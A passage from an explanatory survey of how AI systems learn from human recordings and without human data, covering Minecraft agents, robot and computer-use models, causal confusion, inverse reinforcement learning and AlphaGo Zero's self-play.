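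The labeller needs much less data than the player because it can use the frames after an action as well as those before it. If the inventory opens in the next frame, someone has just pressed the inventory key. The player has only the earlier frames, so it has to predict what the person was about to do. Baker and colleagues found that the labeller used data about a hundred times more efficiently than a player trained on the same recordings. Most of the benefit came from the first 100 hours of labels, which they estimated would have cost about $2,000.

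Just from watching, the player learned to chop down trees, swim, hunt animals and climb by jumping and placing blocks under itself. Getting even one log requires holding down the attack button for 60 steps in a row, which a program that pressed it at random half the time would manage about once in a billion billion attempts. But the player was not good at the game. In an hour it made 0.19 crafting tables on average, while the contractors made 5.44.

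The researchers then fine-tuned the player on videos of the early game and had it practise in Minecraft through reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. It practised for about 14 billion frames, or 22 years of play. Afterwards, it got a diamond in almost 20% of ten-minute games and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People with the same goal got a diamond in 15% of games and a diamond pickaxe in 12%.

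When the researchers gave the same practice to a model that hadn't watched any videos, it never learned to collect logs reliably. The videos had given the other model a starting point it would hardly ever have found through random trials, and practice turned that into a reliable skill.

### Practising in an imagined game

An AI can't always practise in the real environment. A half-trained robot can break things, and an isolated system may have recordings of an activity but no way to try it. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore set out to train a system to get a diamond in Minecraft without letting it interact with the actual game during training. Their system, Dreamer 4, first learns to simulate the game and then practises in the simulation.

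The simulator, or world model, learns to predict the next frame of the game from earlier frames and the player's key presses. Next, the system learns to predict what the human players did and when they completed a task such as mining iron. It then practises by reinforcement learning, starting from a moment in a recording. The system chooses actions, the simulator generates the resulting frames, and the system's own predictions of success provide the reward.

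Hafner and colleagues used 2,541 hours of recorded play by the VPT contractors. All the recordings included the true keys and mouse movements and a log of events in the game. They worked out the rewards from this log. They tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long games in the real Minecraft. The table compares it with two systems that learned from the same recordings but didn't practise.

| | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
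|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4 before practice in the simulator | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4 after practice | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Learning to predict the video helped a great deal even before any practice. Practice then helped most with the later steps, where one would expect compounding errors to do the most harm. Even so, the AI obtained a diamond in only seven games out of a thousand.

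Dreamer 4 also had some explicit teaching. During the test, the researchers gave it a fixed sequence of subtasks, beginning with ten logs and twenty planks, so it did not have to work out the route to a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier version that found diamonds without human data, but it learned by practising in the game, with rewards and a simpler way of crafting.

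Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT, counting all 270,000 hours of web video that OpenAI found. The figure is closer to 28 times if we count only the 70,000 hours OpenAI kept. Every hour of Dreamer 4's data also had true labels, which the web video lacked, and labelled recordings are scarce for most activities.

A separate experiment tested how many action labels the simulator needs. The researchers trained it on all the video but gave it the actions for only 100 hours, about 4% of the total. They then compared its predicted pictures with the real ones and measured its improvement over a simulator trained with no actions. On one measure of picture quality, it improved 85% as much as a simulator given all the actions, and on another it improved just as much. With 10 hours of actions, the figures were 53% and 75%.

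The simulator also applied what it had learned to new places. When only the video from Minecraft's ordinary world was labelled with actions, the simulator achieved more than three-quarters of the possible improvement in two stranger regions, for which it had only unlabelled video. A learner that knows what the keys do in a forest doesn't need to learn them again in a cave full of lava. But this experiment tested the pictures the simulator generated, and the system that found diamonds had action labels for all its video.

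Dreamer 4's simulator is also an imperfect copy of the game. People who played inside it completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. But it uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and objects in the inventory sometimes change for no reason. Practising in the simulator can't correct an AI's mistake about the game if the simulator contains the same mistake.

### Finding out what the keys do

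Ryu, Chen and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did better in October 2026 by dividing the work differently. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) describes their system, Mirror, which has two parts. A planner learns from video to predict what a skilled player's screen would show next, without needing any information about keys. A translator then works out which keys would produce that picture.

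Mirror trained on about 3,000 hours of labelled Minecraft play, without any practice in the game, and got a diamond in 5.5% of attempts, nearly eight times Dreamer 4's rate. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Mirror's planner builds on an NVIDIA video model with 14 billion weights, while Dreamer 4 has 2 billion and learned from the Minecraft recordings alone.

In another version, the translator had no labels and began by pressing keys more or less at random. The planner generated the next picture, and the translator guessed which keys would produce it. It then learned from what those keys actually did in the game. Even a failed attempt gave it a correct example of which picture those keys led to. As the translator improved, it could follow the planner further into the game, where it met new situations to learn from.

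A little randomness keeps the system from getting stuck. The first time the plan calls for breaking a block, the translator can't yet produce the right actions, so the planner keeps generating the same picture until a random variation works. The translator learns from that success and can break blocks in later games. A system exploring entirely at random would also have to find the whole sequence of actions leading up to the block by chance.

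Ryu and colleagues report that this version made an iron pickaxe without rewards or action labels, which no earlier system had done. They also tested it on building a beautiful waterfall and taking an attractive picture of it. No simple verifier can check for beauty, but the planner had watched people do the task. After five hours of practice, Mirror succeeded more often than any other system in the comparison.

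A boxed system with videos of people playing and a copy of the game could discover for itself what the keys do. If it had only the videos, it could learn what good play looks like but not which of its own controls produce it. A few hours of labelled play or a page of the manual could teach it the controls.

The most successful approach to Minecraft so far does not rely on watching people play. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that four copies of Google's general-purpose model finished the game in 27 hours by killing the dragon at its end. The copies wrote 2,783 short programs that used an existing software library to walk, dig and fight, and they read the results as text, without seeing pictures or pressing keys. They died 605 times. Their instructions contained no game strategy, so they presumably knew a lot about Minecraft from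 pretraining. Text can evidently teach a system what to do in the game, but the library handled the movements that VPT and Dreamer 4 had to learn.

### From human hands to robot arms

An AI can use the same keys as a human Minecraft player, but a robot's gripper doesn't work like a human hand, so even a perfect description of a cook's movements would not give the right commands for the robot's motors. Robots also move slowly and break things, so they can't practise as freely as Minecraft players.

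Much of the recent work uses egocentric video, which people film from their own point of view, often with a head-mounted camera. *ACE-Ego-0* (2026) describes how to turn such video into robot training data. Software estimates how the person moved and converts the movement into the format of a robot's actions. The estimates contain errors, so training gives more weight to the reliable ones. Adding 1,480 hours of this video improved the robot model consistently, but about three-quarters of the total training data, 4,530 hours, still came from robots and simulation.

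*EgoStudy* (2026) also represents human and robot movements in a common format, using the motion of the wrist and the positions of the fingertips. It found that skills transferred better from people to robots when the videos showed whole tasks, came from varied sources and had detailed captions. The system learned from recordings of two-armed robots as well as from the videos of people.

A model can also learn from human video without being given the people's actions. In *Ego Guidance* (2026), a model learns from human video to predict what a scene will look like next. It also learns to predict actions, but for that it needs other recordings in which the actions are known. The human video improved a robot's performance on tasks unlike those in its training, and adding more video improved it further. Similarly, the simulator in the Dreamer 4 experiment learned about the world from unlabelled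 video and needed labels mainly to connect that knowledge to the controls.

*HumanScale* (2026) makes a bolder claim in its title, that human video can outperform real-robot data for pretraining. Even if that holds widely, a pretrained robot still has to learn how its own arm responds. *EgoStudy* points out that projects use different robots, models, amounts of computation and tests, so their conclusions are difficult to compare and it is hard to say which approach is best.

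Video of people can help a robot learn more from the same amount of robot data. It has not yet replaced robot data, partly because video barely shows force. A film of someone picking up an egg shows where the fingers went, but almost nothing about how hard they pressed to hold it without breaking it.

### Learning to use a computer from screen recordings

Computer use should be easier to learn from video, since the learner can use the same keyboard and mouse as the person, and the screen shows most of what the person does. If a "K" appears in a document, someone probably pressed the K key. But some actions show up only later. Copying a sentence may change nothing on the screen until the person pastes it, so the labeller has to look ahead.

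The largest attempt is FDM-1, which the company Standard Intelligence announced in February 2026. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes much the same method as VPT's. The company trained a labeller on 40,000 hours of screen recordings from contractors, used it to label a collection of 11 million hours, and then trained FDM-1 on part of that collection. The 40,000 hours with true labels equal less than 0.4% of the collection, but are still about twenty times as many as OpenAI used for Minecraft.

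In the company's tests of mouse control and of handling menus and buttons, training on the guessed labels worked better than training on the contractors' recordings. Typing improved more slowly with the guessed labels, and the company blames the labeller's errors. After fine-tuning on less than an hour of driving data, the model could also steer a real car around a block in San Francisco using the arrow keys on a web page. The demonstrations are promising, but they come from the company that built the model, and most of the tests are its own.

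*VideoAgentTrek* (2025) reports a smaller experiment, in which a trained labelling model, rather than human annotators, turned 39,000 YouTube videos into 1.52 million steps of computer use. Continued pretraining on these steps raised one model's success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a public test of realistic computer tasks, from 9.3% to 15.8%. This gain is little guide to how well the best computer-using systems perform.

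Training a labeller for computer use may not require contractors. *Watch and Learn* (2025) describes training one on a large collection of computer interactions, each showing the screen before and after a known action. The labeller then turned online tutorials into step-by-step examples without manual labelling. Software can produce some of the training interactions by clicking on things and recording what happens, and a boxed system could do this on a computer inside the box.

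A system can also learn from a video in context, without training on it. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (2025) describes a system that searches for relevant tutorials when it gets a task, selects the useful parts and follows them as examples. An isolated system could do this only with videos it had already stored, and a tutorial for an old version of a program might show a button that has since moved.

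## Can an AI learn why people do what they do?

An outdated tutorial causes less trouble for a system that has learned what each click was for. If the save button has moved from the top left corner, a system that has learned only to click there fails, but one that has learned that the person wanted to save a file can look for the button elsewhere.

We might explain why someone clicked where they did by giving the cause, such as a low-battery warning, or the aim, such as saving an afternoon's work. A system can copy the click without having learned either, and a recording doesn't always contain enough information to work them out.

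### Braking because the brake light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example of two models that learn to drive by behavioural cloning. The first sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The second sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions accurately on recordings, but only the second, which has less information, drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

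Suppose a driver brakes for three seconds in a video with ten frames a second. The brake light is already on in 29 of the 30 frames, and it is much easier to detect than a pedestrian. A model that relies on the light gets only the first frame wrong. When that model drives by itself, it doesn't brake, because the light comes on only after braking starts.

This is an example of confounding, in which a common cause makes two things occur together. The pedestrian makes the driver start braking, which turns on the light, and also makes the driver keep braking. Testing the model on new recordings won't reveal the mistake, because a person is driving in those too.

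De Haan's team produced the same effect in Atari games by printing the player's previous action as a number in the corner of the screen. In Pong, the number helped the model predict recorded actions but lowered its score when it played. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in which a model that received the car's recent path predicted recordings better than one that didn't. When it drove, it had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4) and went little more than half as far.

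De Haan and colleagues tested different theories about what causes a person's actions. An image with 30 features has 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible sets of causes. They trained one network that could act on any chosen set, let it play using different sets, and used the scores to work out which features mattered. On two simple control tasks, this took only tens of attempts. They also tried asking an expert what to do in selected situations, which helped on the simple tasks but not in the Atari games.

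A boxed system could use the scores if it had a simulator, but it would need a person to answer the questions. A richer archive, such as one that records where people looked, might also help. *GABRIL* (2025) uses these records to reduce this kind of confusion, since a driver who brakes for a pedestrian is probably not looking at the dashboard.

Information about the past can sometimes help. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that with a lot of training data, robots that used a longer history could react to each new observation and still do better than robots that used a short one. Human demonstrators often act on a plan they began earlier, so the past contains real causes of their actions as well as misleading clues.

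### When a model treats its own guess as evidence

A model can also go wrong because the demonstrator knew something the model doesn't. In *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns, correctly, that the opened box always contains the prize.

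Now the model has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is. It picks one at random, which gives it a one-half chance of finding the prize, but it predicts a prize with certainty because one followed every choice in the recordings.

Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box chosen. By Bayes' rule, the probability of θ after seeing the choice is

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) P(θ)

The factor P(a | θ) belongs in the calculation if the expert chose the action, because that choice depended on θ. If the model chose the action without knowing θ, the choice is no evidence about θ and the factor must be left out. Statisticians write this as P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ), where "do" marks an action that someone set independently of its usual causes.

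The mistake can build up over time. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert is imperfect, pulling the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The table shows how the model's pull should change the odds that the pulled arm, rather than any one other arm, is the best. It also shows how those odds change if the model treats its own pull as the expert's.

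| Result of the pull | Correct change in the odds | Change if the model treats the pull as the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| Pays out | × 3 | × 18 |
| Pays nothing | × 1/3 | × 2 |

The extra factor of six (60% divided by 10%) is so large that even a failure makes the model more confident in the arm it pulled. In one run of twenty pulls, the model chose the same wrong arm nineteen times, won only five times, and never tried the best arm. With the correct calculation, the model was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of each of the three runs.

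Collecting more recordings doesn't fix this, because the model's predictions about the expert were already right. Ortega and colleagues suggest training with an expert who responds to the model's own actions, as in DAgger. They left open the problem of learning from recordings alone. The fault does little harm if the system can see what the expert knew, for example if the boxes were made of glass.

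A language model faces a similar problem when it has to continue text that includes its own words. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes on long tasks when their earlier mistakes were still in the context. Removing older text helped, but asking the models to check their work didn't completely solve the problem. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models had the same weakness, but it disappeared when models reasoned at length before answering.

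In another experiment, researchers inserted one sentence into an agent's reasoning, claiming that its second choice of move was correct. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that the agent always switched to that move if it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, and switched 62.5% of the time if that probability had been 95% or more. Neither experiment directly tests Ortega's explanation, since a model may just be continuing a pattern of errors or following a confident sentence. But both results make it risky to assume that a model can tell its own guesses from facts.

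### Learning to experiment from recordings

Recordings may teach a system how to find causes for itself, even if they can mislead it about what causes what. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares this to learning to be a scientist by reading about other people's experiments.

Each task had five variables, A to E, connected by a new network of causes. An expert program set each variable in turn and observed how the others changed. Then it received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used what it had observed to choose which variables to change. The learner trained only by predicting the expert's actions.

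In all the training recordings, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. In the test, D strongly influenced E. The learner carried out the experiments, found the connection, and earned close to the maximum reward, whereas a learner that had memorised which variables mattered in the recordings would have ignored D. Its choices matched the expert's method better than simple rules did, such as repeating whatever action had given the highest value of E. In a version with ten variables, it also experimented on the right five when a cue marked a combination it had never seen.

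The learner picked up from the recordings a procedure for finding out whether D affected E, but it could not have inferred the answer from them. The procedure worked only because the learner could act during the test. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that just observing the variables at that stage was not enough.

They also found that explanations can determine which of several confounded features a learner relies on. In another task, the object that earned a reward differed from the others in colour, shape and texture all at once, so nothing in the recordings showed which difference mattered. Some learners also had to predict explanations that mentioned only the shape. When the researchers later separated the three features, these learners chose the object with the unusual shape, while learners trained on explanations about texture chose by texture.

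The language model Chinchilla could do something similar from examples in its prompt. After four examples in which the feature that mattered was, say, colour or shape, it worked out by experiment that texture mattered in a new case. It did this reliably only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

These were small, tidy worlds without feedback loops, and the recordings contained well-designed experiments. Real archives contain experiments too, in scientific papers and in programmers' accounts of how they found a bug. A boxed system could learn the method from them, but it would need something inside the box to experiment on. Records of people trying things out may be especially useful. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) found that systems trained only on recordings of AI agents benefited when the data included exploration, because an agent that only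 pursues its task meets fewer situations.

### Working back from behaviour to aims

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's actions and looks for a reward that would explain them. A robot that has learned what a person wants can look for a better way to achieve it, or achieve it in a new setting.

A robot should learn what people want without coming to want the same things itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches people in the morning and should learn that they want coffee, without wanting coffee itself.

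Some ambiguity remains even if the person never makes a mistake. Suppose a man walks a kilometre to a shop. Arriving might be worth ten points to him, or he might gain one point for every 100 metres he walks towards the shop and lose one for every 100 metres back. If he doesn't mind when he gets the points, both add up to ten and explain the same walk. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result that rewards differing only in this way can't be told apart from behaviour. This is fairly harmless, because the same actions are best under both rewards as long as the world works as before.

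The person's beliefs are also unknown. Someone who carries an umbrella on a dry day may expect rain or may just like the umbrella. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour alone doesn't determine both rewards and beliefs. Researchers have a better chance of inferring the beliefs if they already know the reward, as they might for a player trying to win a game.

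### Four explanations of a snooze button

Allowing for human error creates a much worse ambiguity. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes the person's intelligence, habits and biases. A planner and a reward function explain the person's behaviour when p(R) = π, where π is what the person would do in every situation.

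Take a woman who sets her alarm for seven and nearly always presses the snooze button. Here are four explanations.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To get up on time | Fairly sensibly, but badly when she is sleepy |
| To do exactly what she does | She always picks the best action |
| To avoid exactly what she does | She always picks the worst action |
| Nothing | Her habits are fixed, whatever she might want |

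The other explanations fit her behaviour as well as the one at the top, which most of us would choose. The perfectly rational woman gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for everything else. For the woman who always chooses worst, the sign of that reward is reversed and the planner picks the lowest value. For the woman with no preferences, every reward is zero and the planner alone determines what she does.

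Watching her for longer won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. The choice of explanation still matters. A helpful robot that believed she was rational would leave her in bed. If it believed she always chose the worst action, it might take away the snooze button, which she might appreciate, but it might also stop her from eating breakfast and seeing her friends.

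The obvious solution is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Suppose the shortest program for the woman's behaviour is a million bits long, and an instruction such as "apply this planner to this reward" takes a hundred bits. (Both numbers are invented.)

- Any explanation that fits can produce her behaviour with one extra instruction. It therefore can't be shorter than about 999,900 bits, or there would be a shorter program for the behaviour.
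- Each of the three odd explanations needs only a program for her behaviour and a short instruction, such as "reward whatever she does". That comes to about 1,000,100 bits.

The odd explanations are therefore almost as short as any explanation could be. The sensible one also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how strong each bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that this makes it longer. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

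The shortest program for human behaviour might itself work with wants and plans, which would make the sensible explanation about as short as the odd ones. Even then, length would give no reason to prefer the sensible explanation, and another alternative would remain. In this alternative, the woman wants the opposite of everything we thought, and her planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two reversals cancel, so her behaviour stays the same, and the program is hardly any longer.

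To break the tie, we have to assume something about people. A common assumption is that they choose better options more often, with probabilities that satisfy

log(P(a) / P(b)) = Q(a) − Q(b)

Here log is the natural logarithm and Q(a) is the value to the person of choosing a. The formula excludes the woman who always chooses worst. But if she snoozes nine mornings in ten, it makes snoozing worth log 9, or about 2.2 units, more to her than getting up. An AI using the formula can account for random slips, but it would mistake a regular weakness for a preference.

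A more realistic assumption is that sleepy people give too much weight to the next ten minutes. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative because they include a judgement about what counts as a mistake. Researchers can learn something about how people turn aims into actions by studying people whose aims they already know, an approach that *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses. To apply the result to other people, researchers still have to assume that those people make similar mistakes.

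*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that the person starts out badly but improves with practice. The researchers proved that a method for inferring preferences works under some versions of this assumption, and showed that no such guarantee is possible under others.

### Asking, teaching and predicting

The woman could say that she wants to get up at seven. Speech reveals a lot about people's aims, partly because they can describe things they have never managed to do. But speech is also behaviour, so the odd explanations can account for it too. If the woman always picked the worst action, for example, she would say the opposite of what she wanted.

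To learn from a person's words, a system has to assume that people usually mean what they say. This is a far better assumption than perfect rationality, and we rely on it every day. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, a few words about shape answered a question that the actions had left completely open. The assumption doesn't always hold, though. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of questions can change what people say about their own values.

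What people say can also leave their reasons unclear. When people say which of two robot movements they prefer, the system still has to work out why. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which systems learned the wrong reasons even from large numbers of these comparisons.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose turning the process into a cooperative game. The person and the robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. The person might explain how to make coffee and where the spare beans are, and the robot might ask what a button does.

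"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" uses a small example to show why teaching can be better than an expert demonstration. A person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The robot knows only that θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. If the person ignored the robot, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that θ was below a half, estimate its average value as 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the person. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, and the robot takes this to mean that both are useful, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on the items they make and gains 4.1 on the items the robot makes.

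If the person and the robot both choose staples, the person gets 92(1 − θ) in total. If they make some of each, the total is 51. These totals are equal when θ is 41/92, or about 0.45, so above that value the person should make one of each. By symmetry, making one of each remains the better choice until θ reaches 51/92, or about 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a simulated robot with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. Demonstrations designed to be informative led to better results than expert demonstrations. Later researchers worked on harder problems. *AssistanceZero* (2025), for example, uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

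The game makes inference much more efficient, but it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because its rules include the assumption that the person knows what they want and tries to get it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the assumption that the person is rational, but the robot still needs some idea of how the person's choices depend on their aims. The robot also needs the person to be present, so an archive of recorded lessons isn't enough.

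A more practical reply is that a language model told about the woman and her alarm will probably say, as most people would, that she wants to get up but finds it hard. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper from the same year whose title claims that large language models can predict the results of social science experiments. Some predictions may not need much data about people. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) reports success at predicting choices between gambles and between earlier and later rewards.

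The argument assumes an observer who can already predict everything people do, so predicting their behaviour doesn't answer it. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) also found that the models' own choices were more consistently rational than people's, so a model shouldn't assume that people choose as it does. Predictions may also fail when conditions change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this problem for AI agents. An agent's behaviour can fit several internal models of the world that lead to different actions in a new situation.

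Predicting how people judge one another is more useful here. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. They conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Novels, letters and advice columns are full of judgements based on those assumptions. A model that learns to predict these judgements can use the assumptions without anyone writing them down, as long as its builders decide that human judgement is the right standard.

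That is good enough for the snooze button, but less helpful when people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A model could learn to predict both groups' answers, but its builders would still have to decide whose explanations it should act on.

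## What can an AI learn with no human data at all?

The rules of a board game determine who wins, so an AI can learn to play without relying on anyone's judgement or knowing anything about people. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. It learned Go without studying any human games. In Go, two players compete for territory by placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid.

AlphaGo Lee, a predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. It had first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights, so its first moves were essentially random.

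### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with three steps:

- A neural network looks at the position. It gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.
- A search program explores how the game might continue, running 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. It returns to promising moves more often, and the share of visits each move receives becomes a new set of probabilities. AlphaGo Zero uses these to choose its move.
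- After the game, training moves the network's probabilities closer to those from the search, and its estimate closer to the actual result.

The improved network makes the next search better, which gives the network something better to learn from.

At each point in a simulation, the search picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average estimate of the result after that move, P(a) is the network's probability for it, N(a) is its number of visits so far, and N is the total number of visits to all the moves. The constant c controls how much the search explores.

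Suppose there are only two moves and c is 1. The network gives the obvious move a probability of 0.9 and an odd-looking one 0.1. After 100 simulations, the obvious move has 90 visits and an average of 0.1, while the odd one has 10 visits and an average of 0.3. The obvious move scores about 0.20 and the odd one about 0.39, so the next simulation tries the odd move. If its average stays high, it will end up with most of the visits, and the network will learn to give similar moves a higher probability.

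Apart from a small penalty for large weights, the network's error for one position is

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

where v is the network's estimate, z is the actual result (1 or −1), p(a) is the network's probability for a move, and π(a) is the search's. The second part is much the same error that a language model has in pretraining, except that the model predicts the search's choice instead of a person's next word.

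The search gives the network a full set of probabilities to learn from at every move, so Turing's objection that rewards carry very little information doesn't apply. The computer works out these probabilities from the rules, so nobody has to supply them.

### Self-play against human games

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After three days and 4.9 million training games, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many.

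Silver and colleagues then trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and 29 million games. It won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. AlphaGo Master used the same learning method but started from human games.

The researchers also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design only to predict human experts' moves. This network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. The network trained on human games was still better at predicting professionals' moves and the winners of their games.

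That comparison is a little unfair because the network trained on human data only imitated, while the other practised. The match against AlphaGo Master is fairer because both programs practised, but AlphaGo Master also used features of the game that people had chosen by hand. We therefore can't tell whether the human games made it weaker, though they were clearly not necessary.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go. After three hours of training it captured stones greedily, as beginners do, and after 19 hours its play showed the basics of territory. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It learned some things in a strange order, though. People learn almost immediately about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run right across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in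 training.

### What people still supplied

"Without human knowledge" is a slight exaggeration, and Silver and colleagues list what they gave the program:

- the rules, including which moves are legal and what position follows from each one;
- a scoring method that works even if a game stops early, which the usual human methods don't always do;
- a network laid out to match the grid of the board;
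- the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game.

The researchers also borrowed the network's general design from image recognition and tuned the search settings in preliminary runs. None of this is information about which moves are good. But the rules and the scoring method together provide a perfect simulation of the game and a clear winner, which few activities outside games have.

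AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, applied the same approach to other games. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours, given only the rules of each game. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that AlphaZero needed about 44 million games over nine hours of training to beat Stockfish, then the leading chess program. That is nearly 1,400 games a second, which is possible only in a simulation.

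The learning method works for several games, but what a network learns from one game does not carry over to another. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. AlphaZero had to start again from random moves for each game.

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to work out what position follows each move it considers. DeepMind's MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns a substitute for those rules. It turns the board or screen into a set of numbers and learns to predict how an action will change them. From these numbers, it also predicts which moves are good and what the result will be. Like AlphaZero, MuZero was superhuman at Go, chess and shogi. It also achieved the best results to date on Atari video games, without being given a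 simulator to plan with.

MuZero could learn without being given the rules, but it still needed the games themselves. When it made a real move, it relied on a program written by people to apply the rules and keep the score.

### Brackets before English

Self-play also gives the learner useful feedback from the start, because the opponent is always about as good as the learner and somebody wins every game of Go, even if both sides play at random. A system that produced random letters would take a very long time to produce a good sentence, and it would have no way of recognising one.

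Researchers have therefore taken the more modest approach of first training a language model on data that has nothing to do with people, then testing whether it learns from human text more quickly. They call the first stage pre-pretraining.

*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) used strings of many kinds of bracket, such as "([{])}". Every bracket that opens must close later, but the pairs may cross. To predict these strings, a model has to keep track of which brackets are still open. Similarly, in the English sentence "The keys to the old cabinet are here", a reader has to remember "keys" to expect "are".

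After a short period of training on brackets, a model with a billion weights needed 33% fewer tokens in total to reach the same error on English as it did without the brackets. Random strings made the later learning worse, so extra training alone doesn't explain the benefit. Too much training on brackets also did harm.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained a language model on moving patterns on a grid. Each of the 144 cells is in one of ten states, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its neighbours, according to a rule set by a small neural network with random weights. The language model reads a series of these grids and predicts what comes next. Every series has a new rule, so the model can't memorise one and has to work it out from the earlier grids in the series, which is good practice for in-context learning.

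The researchers measured the result in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. After first training on 164 million tokens of grid patterns, models with up to three billion weights typically had 4–6% lower perplexity on human text and learned up to 1.6 times faster. The patterns worked better as a first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. But the effect on reasoning was often small. On one set of school mathematics problems, the model solved 37.9% when given 32 attempts at each, up from 36.6%.

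The biggest saving comes from *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), in which models were trained partly on sequences produced by simple algorithms. These sequences made up only 0.1–0.3% of the training data. The models reached the usual error with 55% of the original data for English, 67% for computer code and 86% for mathematics.

### A model that invents its own lessons

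In those experiments, people chose the brackets, grids and algorithms. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) instead used a second model to generate the training data. Both models start with random weights. The generator writes short programs in a very simple programming language, and the learner predicts what they will print. In principle, the language can express anything a computer can calculate.

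Most random programs are dull, so the generator needs a reward for interesting ones. The researchers reward a program if learning from it would change the learner's weights in a similar direction to the learner's progress so far. A program that the learner has mastered would hardly change the weights, and one that prints noise would change them in no consistent direction. Rewarding programs for being hard to predict would be a mistake, because random output is the hardest to predict and the learner can learn nothing from it.

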